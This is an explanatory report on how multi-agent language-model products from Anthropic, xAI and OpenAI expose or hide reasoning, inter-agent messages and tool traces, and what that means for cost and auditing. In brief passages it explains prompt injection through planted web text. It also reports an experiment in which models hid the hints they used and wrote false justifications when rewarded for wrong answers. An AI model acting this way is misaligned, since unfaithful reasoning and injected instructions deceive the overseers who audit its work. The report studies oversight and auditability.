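# Showing the intermediate reasoning of multi-agent language-model systems: benefits, performance costs and risks of exploitation

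## What a multi-agent system can show, and to whom

In a multi-agent language-model system, several instances of a language model divide a task and exchange messages before the user gets an answer. Companies sell such systems for research, programming and other work that takes many steps. The user never sees most of the text the models write along the way. The company that runs the models may withhold part of it even from developers who pay for access, while an auditor may want all of it after an accident. How much a provider should show, and to whom, depends on how far readers can trust the text and on the drawbacks of showing it.

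### One research request from start to finish

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes text, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and continues until it has finished. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a system in which several agents do research together. One test request was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Anthropic reports that a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the multi-agent system found the answers.

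In that design the request goes first to a lead agent, which divides the task, instructs the other agents and writes the final answer. It begins by thinking in writing: which tools fit the question, how many helpers it needs, what each of them should do. This working text is its chain of thought. The lead agent also saves its plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the conversation once it passes 200,000 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

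The lead agent then creates a subagent for each part of the task and sends it an instruction. Any instruction, question or result that one agent sends to another is an inter-agent message. Anthropic found that a usable instruction needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent wrote much less. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Nobody could have traced that failure from the final answer, because the fault was in a message that the user never saw.

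Each subagent then works on its part by making tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine. Between calls it writes more chain of thought to evaluate the results and refine its next query. It then summarizes its findings in a report for the lead agent. The lead agent reads the reports and starts more subagents if something is missing. It then passes the findings to another agent, which adds citations before the user sees an answer.

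The surrounding software can store the whole sequence as a run record. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing* describes one kind, called a trace, which lists the model's responses, its tool calls and the work it delegated to other agents, with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. The company that runs the model decides whether a run record also includes the chains of thought.

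### Layers and audiences

A provider could therefore show several layers of material. The final answer is the outermost layer, followed by the tool calls with their results and the messages between agents. The next layer is the reasoning, shown either as a full chain of thought or as a reasoning summary, a shorter rewritten version. The deepest layer is the model's internal states, the arrays of numbers it computes for every token. Human readers can't interpret these without special tools, but some experimental agents pass them to one another in place of words.

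It matters who writes each layer. Software logs each tool call as it happens, so the log does not depend on the model's account of itself. The agent writes its own messages and chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a different model summarizes the agent's chain of thought, and the agent never receives the summary.

As of November 2026, a developer using a Claude model can choose to receive summaries, short progress updates, or an empty field in place of the reasoning. Progress updates are usually a sentence or two, written for a person watching the agent work, about what it has just found and what it will do next. No setting returns the raw chain of thought, and the newest models return the empty field by default. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose raw reasoning either, and it supplies a summary only if the developer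 asks for one.

Both companies also return the full chain of thought in an encrypted form that only the provider can read. The developer's program stores it and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

The technology does not require any of this. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return its raw chain of thought by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

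*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, distinguishes five audiences: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties whom a system affects. It proposes keeping one underlying record and deriving different views from it. Users would get a plain-language summary and a way to appeal, developers would get debugging traces, and auditors would get signed, reproducible evidence. The proposal is sensible, but the survey reports no test of it on a deployed system.

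That list omits two audiences: other agents, and outsiders with interests of their own, such as competitors and attackers. Agents usually see only part of one another's work. In Anthropic's design, for example, the lead agent gets a subagent's findings but not the reasoning behind them. Providers can also restrict what models see, much as they do with people. When a developer moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the second model cannot read the first one's encrypted reasoning, and the system drops it.

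A layer can be visible to one audience and hidden from another. An auditor can read chains of thought under a confidentiality agreement while customers see none. A developer can receive summaries and keep them out of the product. A provider can encrypt inter-agent messages so that the receiving agent can read them but the customer cannot, as OpenAI has done in its coding product Codex. The separation is weakest between customers and outsiders, because a competitor can open an ordinary account and see whatever the provider shows to every customer.

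### A run of 9,500 tokens

In an invented example, three subagents each write 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token report. The lead agent writes three 300-token instructions, 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. The table adds these layers one at a time to show their relative sizes, starting with what every user sees.

| Text | Tokens | Running total | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
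| Final answer | 500 | 500 | 5% |
| Subagents' reports | 600 | 1,100 | 12% |
| Lead agent's instructions | 900 | 2,000 | 21% |
| Lead agent's chain of thought | 1,500 | 3,500 | 37% |
| Subagents' chains of thought | 6,000 | 9,500 | 100% |

A user who sees only the answer sees about 5% of what the models generated, and one who also sees the messages sees about 21%. The lead agent, which approves the answer, has access to 37% because it never reads the subagents' reasoning. A subagent has access to its own instruction, reasoning and report, a total of 2,500 tokens, or 26%. Nobody can review the whole run later unless someone stores the chains of thought.

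Reasoning makes up 79% of the generated tokens in this example. That share is plausible, since reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) in a sample response in OpenAI's documentation, though one sample can't establish what is typical. The share of tokens also doesn't measure how much the reasoning tells a reader. Chains of thought contain repetition and abandoned attempts, and 900 tokens of instructions may explain a failure better than 6,000 tokens of reasoning. The count excludes the web pages that the subagents read, because no agent generated them. A reasoning summary would add new text about the 7,500 reasoning tokens without revealing any of them.

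### What showing the work costs

Customers pay by the token, and multi-agent systems use many tokens. In Anthropic's data from 2025, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Hiding the reasoning does not remove this cost, because both Anthropic and OpenAI charge for reasoning that the customer never sees. According to Anthropic, leaving the text out "reduces latency, not cost". An OpenAI customer can even reach the token limit while the model is still reasoning, and pay for a response with no visible text. Showing the reasoning adds to the bill mainly when agents have to write more than the task requires, or when a person or another model has to read the result.

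Streaming the reasoning to the screen delays the first word of the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the larger delay came from dividing the work among agents, because the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and one slow search could hold up the whole system. Showing the work does not shorten that wait, but it may make it easier to bear, and Raza and colleagues list clear status indicators among the things that users of long-running agents need.

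Engineering complexity grows with the number of agents. Even with a single agent, the developer's program has to store encrypted reasoning and return it unchanged; on the newest Claude models, editing an earlier message can make the next request fail. With several agents, the record must also show which agent made each decision, which message prompted it, and which tool supplied the evidence. Raza and colleagues suggest linking the agents' separate records into a graph that an auditor could replay. They also point out that some behaviour, such as how a group settles a disagreement, belongs to no single agent, so a complete set of individual logs may not be enough to explain it.

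Providers' most visible concern about showing reasoning is copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. A full chain of thought is good training material because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic says it returns summaries of the reasoning to prevent misuse, and several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, under a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction".

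In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Visible reasoning could help the attacker see which wording works. It can also mislead the people and programs that check the agent. According to an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) about research into written reasoning, a convincing explanation can let a violation pass unnoticed.

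### Faithfulness

That danger exists because a chain of thought may not match what happened inside the model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately written reasoning reflects what determined the output. If faithfulness is low, a provider could disclose every token of a run and still mislead the reader about why the system acted as it did.

The best-known figures on this worry come from an Anthropic experiment of April 2025. According to Exame, the researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't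 mention using the hints.

Inventing a justification is plainly unfaithful, but leaving out a hint is harder to judge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many simultaneous operations, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. The paper, which appeared at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, first reproduces the bleak result. With hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, the test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains from three small open-weight models as unfaithful.

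They then ran other tests on the same chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of these tests.

Their most direct evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, *x* the question, *x′* the question with the hint added, *c* the chain of thought written without the hint, and *c′* the chain written with it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

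- direct effect = *p*(*x′*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c′*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in a model's output when the hint is added to the question but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out of the question but the reasoning it produced is kept. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint influenced the output through the written steps even though they never mentioned it.

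The result is limited because Zaman and Srivastava did not test Claude or DeepSeek R1, and the pattern varied with the kind of hint. When the hint was in the question's metadata and gave the answer away, the direct route generally dominated, which looks more like justification after the fact. They also sampled many chains per question. With the professor hint, one model produced at least one chain that mentioned the hint within sixteen attempts about 90% of the time. But the model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. With such errors, false mentions accumulate as more chains are judged. But judging errors alone do not easily explain why extra attempts made little difference in the small models for the other two hints.

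In their reply, Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that a chain of thought can be a working part of the computation, but this is less reassuring for someone overseeing an agent than it may sound. An auditor who wants to know whether a planted sentence swayed the agent still needs the chain to mention that sentence in the run that took place, and a mention in one of sixteen runs is not enough.

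Both experiments used single models answering test questions. Dividing the work among agents adds another point at which information can be left out. Suppose a subagent reads a misleading web page, reaches a conclusion because of it, and doesn't mention the page in its 200-token report. The lead agent's chain of thought could then be faithful to the report and still contain no trace of the page. The subagent's tool calls would at least show that it had opened the page.

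## Research agents from xAI and Anthropic: hidden and recorded subagent work

Someone who can read a subagent's tool calls can find a misleading source that its report leaves out. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Anthropic both sell multi-agent research, but xAI returns nothing readable from its subagents. Anthropic's service for developers keeps a separate history for each subagent, and developers can read most of it. Extra agents cost money with either company, and customers who can't see the agents' work will find it hard to tell whether they were worth paying for.

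### Grok 4.20 multi-agent

xAI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation page for the product, describes a model that developers call much like any other, under the name grok-4.20-multi-agent. As of November 2026 xAI still labels it a beta version. The developer chooses either 4 or 16 agents, in most programming interfaces through the setting for reasoning effort: "low" and "medium" start 4 agents, "high" and "xhigh" start 16. xAI recommends the larger group for complex research and warns that it uses more tokens and takes longer. The agents discuss the question and can search the web or run code, and a lead agent turns the discussion into an answer.

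The developer receives the lead agent's answer and tool calls. xAI encrypts everything the subagents produced, including their reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and leaves it out of the response unless the developer turns on use_encrypted_content. xAI says this keeps the default response "clean and focused". That would justify omitting the subagents' work by default, but it doesn't explain why developers who ask for the work get it in a form nobody outside xAI can read. Protection against distillation would explain the encryption, though xAI doesn't mention it.

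According to xAI, the encrypted block preserves the full multi-agent context for follow-up questions. In one of xAI's sample conversations, a user asks about the leading approaches to carbon capture and then asks which is cheapest per ton. The subagents may have found cost figures in the first round that the lead agent left out of its answer. If only the answer were kept, the agents would have to search for them again. Presumably the developer's program sends the block back with the next question and xAI's servers decrypt it, as happens with the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI return, but xAI doesn't describe the steps. Developers can also continue a conversation by supplying the ID of the previous response, but xAI doesn't state whether this restores the subagents' work or only the visible exchange.

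Either way, the customer may have a record of the run but be unable to check it, as with the encrypted messages in OpenAI's Codex. Despite such measures, outsiders ran campaigns in 2026 to extract hidden reasoning.

One partial way around the encryption is for a developer to run a remote tool that uses MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The product works with these tools, though it does not accept a developer's own functions as tools. The developer should see requests to the tool from any agent arrive at their own server, but the searches that subagents run elsewhere would stay hidden.

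### Five sample bills

xAI bills the tokens of every agent, including input and reasoning, and every tool call that any agent makes on its servers. Some real figures appear in Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, a page from a network company that offers access to the model. Cloudflare ran five sample requests at the start of May 2026 and published the complete responses.

The first request, for the three laws of thermodynamics, used no tools and ran at "medium" effort, which means 4 agents according to xAI's table. The response records 3,159 output tokens, of which 2,704 were reasoning and the remaining 455, or 14%, were the answer. The answer's share is smaller in the other four responses.

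| Request | Output tokens | Reasoning tokens | Readable tokens | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laws of thermodynamics | 3,159 | 2,704 | 455 | 14% |
| Why the moon looks larger near the horizon | 2,319 | 2,230 | 89 | 4% |
| One dish a day for three days in Tokyo | 6,443 | 6,288 | 155 | 2% |
| The week's news about xAI | 8,087 | 7,740 | 347 | 4% |
| When two trains meet | 2,560 | 2,384 | 176 | 7% |
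| All five | 22,568 | 21,346 | 1,222 | 5% |

The readable tokens roughly match the length of the printed answers. The 67-word answer about the moon, for instance, accounts for 89 tokens. The subagents' reports to the lead agent therefore apparently count as reasoning too. A large hidden share also occurs outside multi-agent systems, as in the OpenAI sample mentioned earlier, where reasoning made up 86% of the output. But the Grok customer also gets no breakdown by agent, and so can't tell whether the 2,704 tokens are useful contributions from four agents or the same reasoning repeated four times.

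Input tokens also add to the bill. The thermodynamics question is seven words long, but the response lists 11,014 input tokens. Much of that is probably instructions to the agents and text that they read from one another, though the response doesn't count the two separately.

The news request has the least complete record. The response shows five web calls (four searches and a visit to xAI's news page), but the usage section lists 21 web searches. Subagents presumably made the other 16. The customer can't see what they searched for or whether they repeated one another's queries. The answer cites four web pages, but the record shows an agent opening only one of them, so a reader can't tell whether any agent read the other three or only saw them in search results. The response also contains five reasoning entries with empty summaries, although the recorded settings specify detailed summaries.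 According to the cost figures in the responses, this request cost about 16 times as much as the one about thermodynamics.

Four of these five requests are too simple to need several agents. The samples show how xAI accounts for hidden work, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a typical research task.

### Anthropic's research system

In a 2025 engineering account, Anthropic reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. The gain is presumably relative, but Anthropic published neither the two scores nor the questions, so it could be a rise from 20% of answers correct to 38%, or from 50% to 95%.

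The multi-agent system probably also used far more tokens. Anthropic's figures are four times as many tokens as ordinary chat for a single agent and fifteen times as many for a multi-agent system, which imply that several agents use nearly four times as many tokens as one. If that ratio also held on the evaluation, which Anthropic does not state, the multi-agent system would have achieved about half as much performance per token. The extra tokens may still be worth their cost when the answer is valuable enough, which is how Anthropic presents the trade-off.

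Anthropic attributes most of the benefit of using several agents to the larger number of tokens they can devote to a task. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test in which agents look for hard-to-find information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. However, switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens did.

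Early versions of Anthropic's system wasted tokens, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the agents' instructions. Finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than 10 subagents. Under these rules, the thermodynamics question would go to a single agent, whereas xAI's product uses at least four.

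In Anthropic's system, the lead agent started three to five subagents at once, and each subagent made three or more tool calls at once. These two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with early versions that searched one step at a time. But while the lead agent waited for a group of subagents, it could not redirect one that had gone wrong, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. Anthropic expected that letting agents work without waiting would remove this bottleneck but make it harder to keep results consistent and stop errors from spreading.

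#### Finding faults without reading conversations

Users complained that the agents were "not finding obvious information", and Anthropic's engineers could not see why. The agents might have written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. Rerunning a request might not reveal the cause, because an agent can take a different path each time, even with an identical prompt. Anthropic then added full tracing of production runs, which it reports let engineers diagnose failures and fix them systematically. It also says that its engineers monitored the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations.

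Anthropic doesn't list what the traces contained, and it's unclear how much one can diagnose from the structure of a run alone. The structure shows a failed tool call or a subagent that never finishes, but judging whether a query was bad requires knowing its wording and what the user had asked.

Engineers also diagnosed faults by watching simulated runs step by step, with the real prompts and tools. They saw agents keep searching when they already had enough results. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers. It seems likely that records stripped of conversation text are good for finding faults in how agents work together, and that errors of judgement are easier to find in test runs, where no user's privacy is at risk.

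### What developers see of subagents now

The 2025 account is about the Research feature that Anthropic built for Claude's users. Anthropic now also offers Managed Agents, a service in which developers can build their own multi-agent systems. According to its documentation as of November 2026, *Multiagent orchestration*, each subagent works in its own thread, with a separate conversation history that the developer can list, read and stream while the agent is working. An agent can also write a program that runs many other agents in the background while it does other work, which removes part of the waiting in the 2025 design. The developer can read those agents' threads too.

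In May 2026, Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* described a record with two levels of detail. The main thread showed when each subagent started and stopped, what the agents reported to one another, and any request for permission to use a tool. Developers had to open a subagent's own thread to see its individual tool calls.

Even these records omit the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Events*, the technical reference for them, lists content for inter-agent messages and inputs for tool calls. For reasoning, it lists only an event that marks when the agent was thinking, "a progress signal, not a content carrier". Anthropic announced the service's multi-agent features in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) and promised there that developers could trace which agent did what, in what order, "and why". The event stream shows what each agent did and in what order, but developers have to infer why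 from the messages and tool calls.

Some messages between models are hidden too. A developer can let the main agent consult an advisor, a second model that gives guidance during a task. If the advisor is the newest Opus model, the agent reads the full advice while the developer sees only a placeholder. Claude Opus 4.8 returns its advice in plain text, but some agent models can only be paired with advisors whose advice Anthropic withholds. Anthropic also warns that a model's policy on showing advice can change without any change to the programming interface. The advisor's own reasoning is never available. When the advice is hidden, a developer might see an agent abandon its plan right after a consultation and have no record of the advice that caused it.

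For ordinary subagents, though, the record would let a developer diagnose the failure caused by the vague semiconductor instruction described earlier. The developer could read the instruction and see from the tool calls that two subagents had run the same searches. Anthropic also reports token usage for each thread, so the developer could work out what the duplicate searches cost. A Grok customer with the same problem would see a weak answer and a larger bill.

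Managed Agents keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic therefore excludes the service from its zero-data-retention arrangement, except for customers who host the agents themselves. For the same reason, it does not offer the service for health data covered by the American privacy law HIPAA, so a hospital can't use it to track what each subagent did with a patient's file.

### One agent or several, with the same tokens

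Anthropic's evaluation compared a larger system with a smaller one, so it cannot show whether dividing the work helped or whether one agent would have done as well with more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Stanford researchers Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to separate these effects by giving single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens. This budget covered tokens spent on reasoning but not prompts or final answers. They tested the open-weight models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

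The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They require several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film, where that person was born and which river runs through the town. The single agent answered in one call with the whole budget. The researchers compared it with five multi-agent designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, each worker handles one step and passes its output on, and a last agent writes the answer.
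- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticize each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
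|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent does worse than most of the groups at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, it has the highest average. Its lead over the best group is clearest at 1,000 tokens, where it is three percentage points, and almost disappears by 10,000.

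The budgets are upper limits, however, and at the high end the groups used much more of theirs than the single agent did. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent used 1,307 on average and the ensemble used 5,571, more than four times as many. The extra tokens let the ensemble catch up, and both answered 26.3% of the questions correctly.

The result has exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000, debate reached 47.0%, while the plain single agent reached 41.9% (upper confidence limit 42.5%). Prompting the single agent to analyse the question from several angles before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent is the strongest default, which fits the averages, but someone using this model on this kind of question would have a reason to try debate.

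#### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that agents in a group pass on. If the messages derive entirely from *C*, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Whatever an agent could work out from the messages, an agent with *C* could work out too, by writing the same messages to itself first. The best achievable error rate with *C* is therefore never higher than with *M*.

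One of the argument's two assumptions is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models do not. To test this, the researchers corrupted Qwen3's written reasoning before it produced an answer. When they replaced 70% of the text with random tokens or a mask symbol, the sequential group did better than the single agent. The single agent still did better when they inserted irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a web search might return.

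The theorem's other assumption, that all the information is in *C* from the start, matters more for research products. A subagent that searches the web brings back material the lead agent did not have, and there may be more of it than a single agent's context can hold. Anthropic recommends multi-agent systems for this kind of work and advised in 2025 against using them where all agents need the same context. The models in the experiment had no search tools, so the 90.2% gain and the equal-token result can both be right.

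The inequality also applies to the person reading the answer, who may never see a fact that a subagent left out of its report. Users could recover such facts if they could see the subagents' reasoning, but Tran and Kiela's error analysis suggests that they would seldom find a correct answer that the group had dropped. Tran and Kiela examined 1,175 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The sequential group got 838 of them wrong. By Tran and Kiela's percentages, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the agents' reasoning in about 42 of those cases, or 5%. Even then, a user reading all the reasoning would have had to recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones.

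#### Counting hidden tokens

In Tran and Kiela's study, the model that produced an answer also graded it against the reference answer, so some scores may be inaccurate. The comparison also leaves out the cost of prompts. In a sequential group, each worker's prompt repeats the question, the plan and all the earlier outputs, and the customer pays for that text each time.

Outsiders cannot reliably hold token use equal when the provider controls the count. Google treats Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, so a model can exceed it or fall short. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and a budget of 10,000, Google's interface reported nearly the same number of thinking tokens for the single agent (1,687) and the sequential group (1,681). From the length of the visible reasoning text, Tran and Kiela estimated about 359 tokens for the single agent and 977 for the group. At a budget of 100, the estimates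 were 177 and 670, so the group's advantage at the lowest setting may partly come from exceeding the limit by more. The results for the two open-weight models are more trustworthy on this point because the researchers could impose the limit themselves.

On current evidence, several agents are worth trying when a task breaks into independent searches, or when speed matters more than cost. Customers can test this on their own tasks by comparing the answers from one agent with those from several. With Managed Agents, they can also use the threads to identify and drop subagents that use many tokens without reporting anything useful. Grok lets them switch between 16 agents and 4, but gives them no readable record of which agents contributed.

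## OpenAI Codex: encrypted instructions between agents

OpenAI's coding tool Codex hides less of its subagents' work than Grok does. A developer can read the commands a subagent ran, the files it changed and the result it returned. But since June 2026, Codex has encrypted the instructions a lead agent sends to its subagents. In July, OpenAI made this design compulsory for two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Developers objected because they had used those instructions to find out why a run went wrong.

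### From an option to a requirement

The command-line version of Codex runs on the developer's own machine and calls OpenAI's models over the internet. The program is open source, so outsiders can follow changes to it on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. According to OpenAI's guide *Subagents*, as of May 2026 Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them, and by default those subagents could not start others. A user might ask Codex to review a code change with one agent looking for security problems, another for bugs and a third for unreliable tests. The user could switch between the agents' threads to inspect their work in progress.

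Codex has two systems for coordinating agents, MultiAgentV1 and the newer MultiAgentV2. At the end of May, the contributor aibrahim-oai proposed a set of changes, beginning with *Persist multi-agent version metadata* (2026), to record which system a conversation uses and let a model's settings determine the choice. These changes would explain how OpenAI could later require the newer system for only some models.

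On 5 June OpenAI merged pull request 26210 (a proposed change to the program's code), titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". *Regression* (2026), a public complaint filed in the repository by the user ignatremizov, confirms the title and date and places the affected versions after 0.137.0. Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, gives the release dates in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*. The encryption first shipped in version 0.138.0 on 8 June. Version 0.144.4, released on 14 July, made MultiAgentV2 the default for Sol and Terra, and from then on their users could not avoid it.

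Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, kept the readable system. Accounts of the older GPT-5.5 differ. According to The Decoder's July news article *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, the setting that should have turned encryption off did not work for GPT-5.5 for a time, and OpenAI then apparently switched the model back to readable messages. Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* still lists GPT-5.5 among the models that force the encrypted system.

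### What the local record lost

A lead agent in Codex delegates by calling spawn_agent to create a subagent with a task, send_message to pass on further information, or followup_task to assign more work. Each call contains a message in ordinary language. Before June, the message reached the developer's machine as readable text, and Codex saved it in the local run record. *Codex Is Still Open Source*, an essay about the change, gives a typical example: "Review the authentication changes and report regressions."

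With the encrypted system, the same delegation works like this:

1. The lead agent's model, running on OpenAI's servers, writes the instruction.
2. OpenAI's servers encrypt it and send the ciphertext to Codex on the developer's machine.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in a field called encrypted_content and leaves the ordinary content field empty.
4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the ciphertext back to OpenAI.
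5. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and give the readable instruction to the subagent's model.

The developer's machine never holds the readable text, and only OpenAI has the key. The rest of the record is much as it was.

| Part of the local run record | Before the change | With encrypted MultiAgentV2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Readable | Readable |
| When the lead agent started each subagent | Readable | Readable |
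| The task it gave the subagent | Readable | Encrypted |
| Later messages and follow-up tasks | Readable | Encrypted |
| The subagent's tool calls, commands and their output | Readable | Readable |
| The files it changed | Readable | Readable |
| The result it returned | Readable | Readable |
| The agents' chains of thought | Encrypted | Encrypted |

OpenAI also removed the instruction from other places where it might have appeared. One code change removed the on-screen previews of encrypted tasks. Another, pull request 33030, removed the task text from the output of list_agents, a tool that lists the agents in a run. Vaughan dates that change to 14 July, the day OpenAI released version 0.144.4. Developers therefore could not recover the instruction simply by editing the open-source program to restore a display option.

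Before June, Codex already stored encrypted chains of thought and, when a session grew too long, an encrypted, compressed version of the earlier conversation. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that an instruction is different in kind because it sets another agent to work, while a chain of thought helps a model reach its own answer. An instruction is also the actual text that the subagent received, whereas a chain of thought may be unfaithful. The instruction therefore shows what the subagent was asked to do, though it can't prove why the subagent acted as it did.

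The encryption also has practical side effects. According to The Decoder, several developers say delegation failed because the message could not be decrypted, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. Developers also can't hand the task to another company's model, because only OpenAI can decrypt the instruction.

### One deleted file

Suppose a developer asks Codex to remove unused login code from a project that contains a web app and a mobile app. The lead agent gives the job to a subagent, which searches the web app's folder for references to legacy_token.py, finds none and deletes the file. The web app's tests pass, and the subagent reports that it has removed one unused file. But the mobile app still used that file, and the next day nobody can log in to it.

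The lead agent may have written, "Delete any login file that the web app does not use", in which case the subagent followed a faulty instruction. Or it may have written, "Delete any login file that neither app uses", and the subagent searched only one app. The readable part of the record could be identical in both cases.

The remedy depends on which agent was at fault. If the lead agent gave a bad instruction, the developer could add a line to AGENTS.md, the project's file of standing instructions, requiring the lead agent to name both apps whenever it delegates. If the subagent ignored a correct instruction, a rule that subagents must search the whole project before deleting a file would be more useful.

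The commands alone give the developer little basis for deciding whether the instruction or its execution was at fault. If lead agents omit one of the apps from 5% of such instructions, and subagents told to check both apps check only one in 5% of cases, then a bad instruction produces this record in 5 runs out of 100 and bad execution produces it in 4.75 (5% of the other 95). The two explanations are almost equally likely. If the developer could read the instruction, they would know which error occurred. Running the request again might not show this, because the lead agent could word the task differently.

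A third cause of failure is poor orchestration. Pareekh Jain, an industry analyst quoted by Vaughan, says developers can no longer distinguish it from incorrect delegation or faulty model reasoning. For example, two subagents might each receive a sensible task and still overwrite each other's changes. The record would show both sets of edits, but not whether the lead agent had warned either subagent about the other.

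Developers also used the instructions before anything had failed. Vaughan points out that teams improve their AGENTS.md files by watching how the lead agent divides up work, and that security staff may need to know whether it passed a password or an internal address to a subagent. According to the May version of the Codex guide, when a subagent asked for permission to do something, the user could open its thread before deciding. Users can still open the thread, but they now have to judge the command without knowing what task it was meant to serve.

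### A readable copy beside the encrypted one

The user ignatremizov is Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. He opened his complaint on 13 June as issue 28058 and called the change a regression, meaning an update that breaks something that used to work. According to *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, he said nobody wants to build Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and then be unable to audit it.

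He proposes that OpenAI keep delivering the encrypted message to the subagent but add a second field to each of the three delegation tools, with the task in readable form. Codex would save that field in the local history and in its traces. In the example of the deleted file, the developer could open the record and read the task next to the ciphertext to see whether it mentioned the mobile app.

Remizov also built a modified version of Codex to demonstrate the idea. Vaughan describes three settings: encrypted messages only, encrypted messages with a readable copy, and plain text. The program shows the readable task on screen, identifies the sender in the subagent's history, and limits each message to 8 KiB (roughly 1,300 English words) to keep the records from growing without bound. Because the build is unofficial, its users have to keep up with OpenAI's security fixes themselves.

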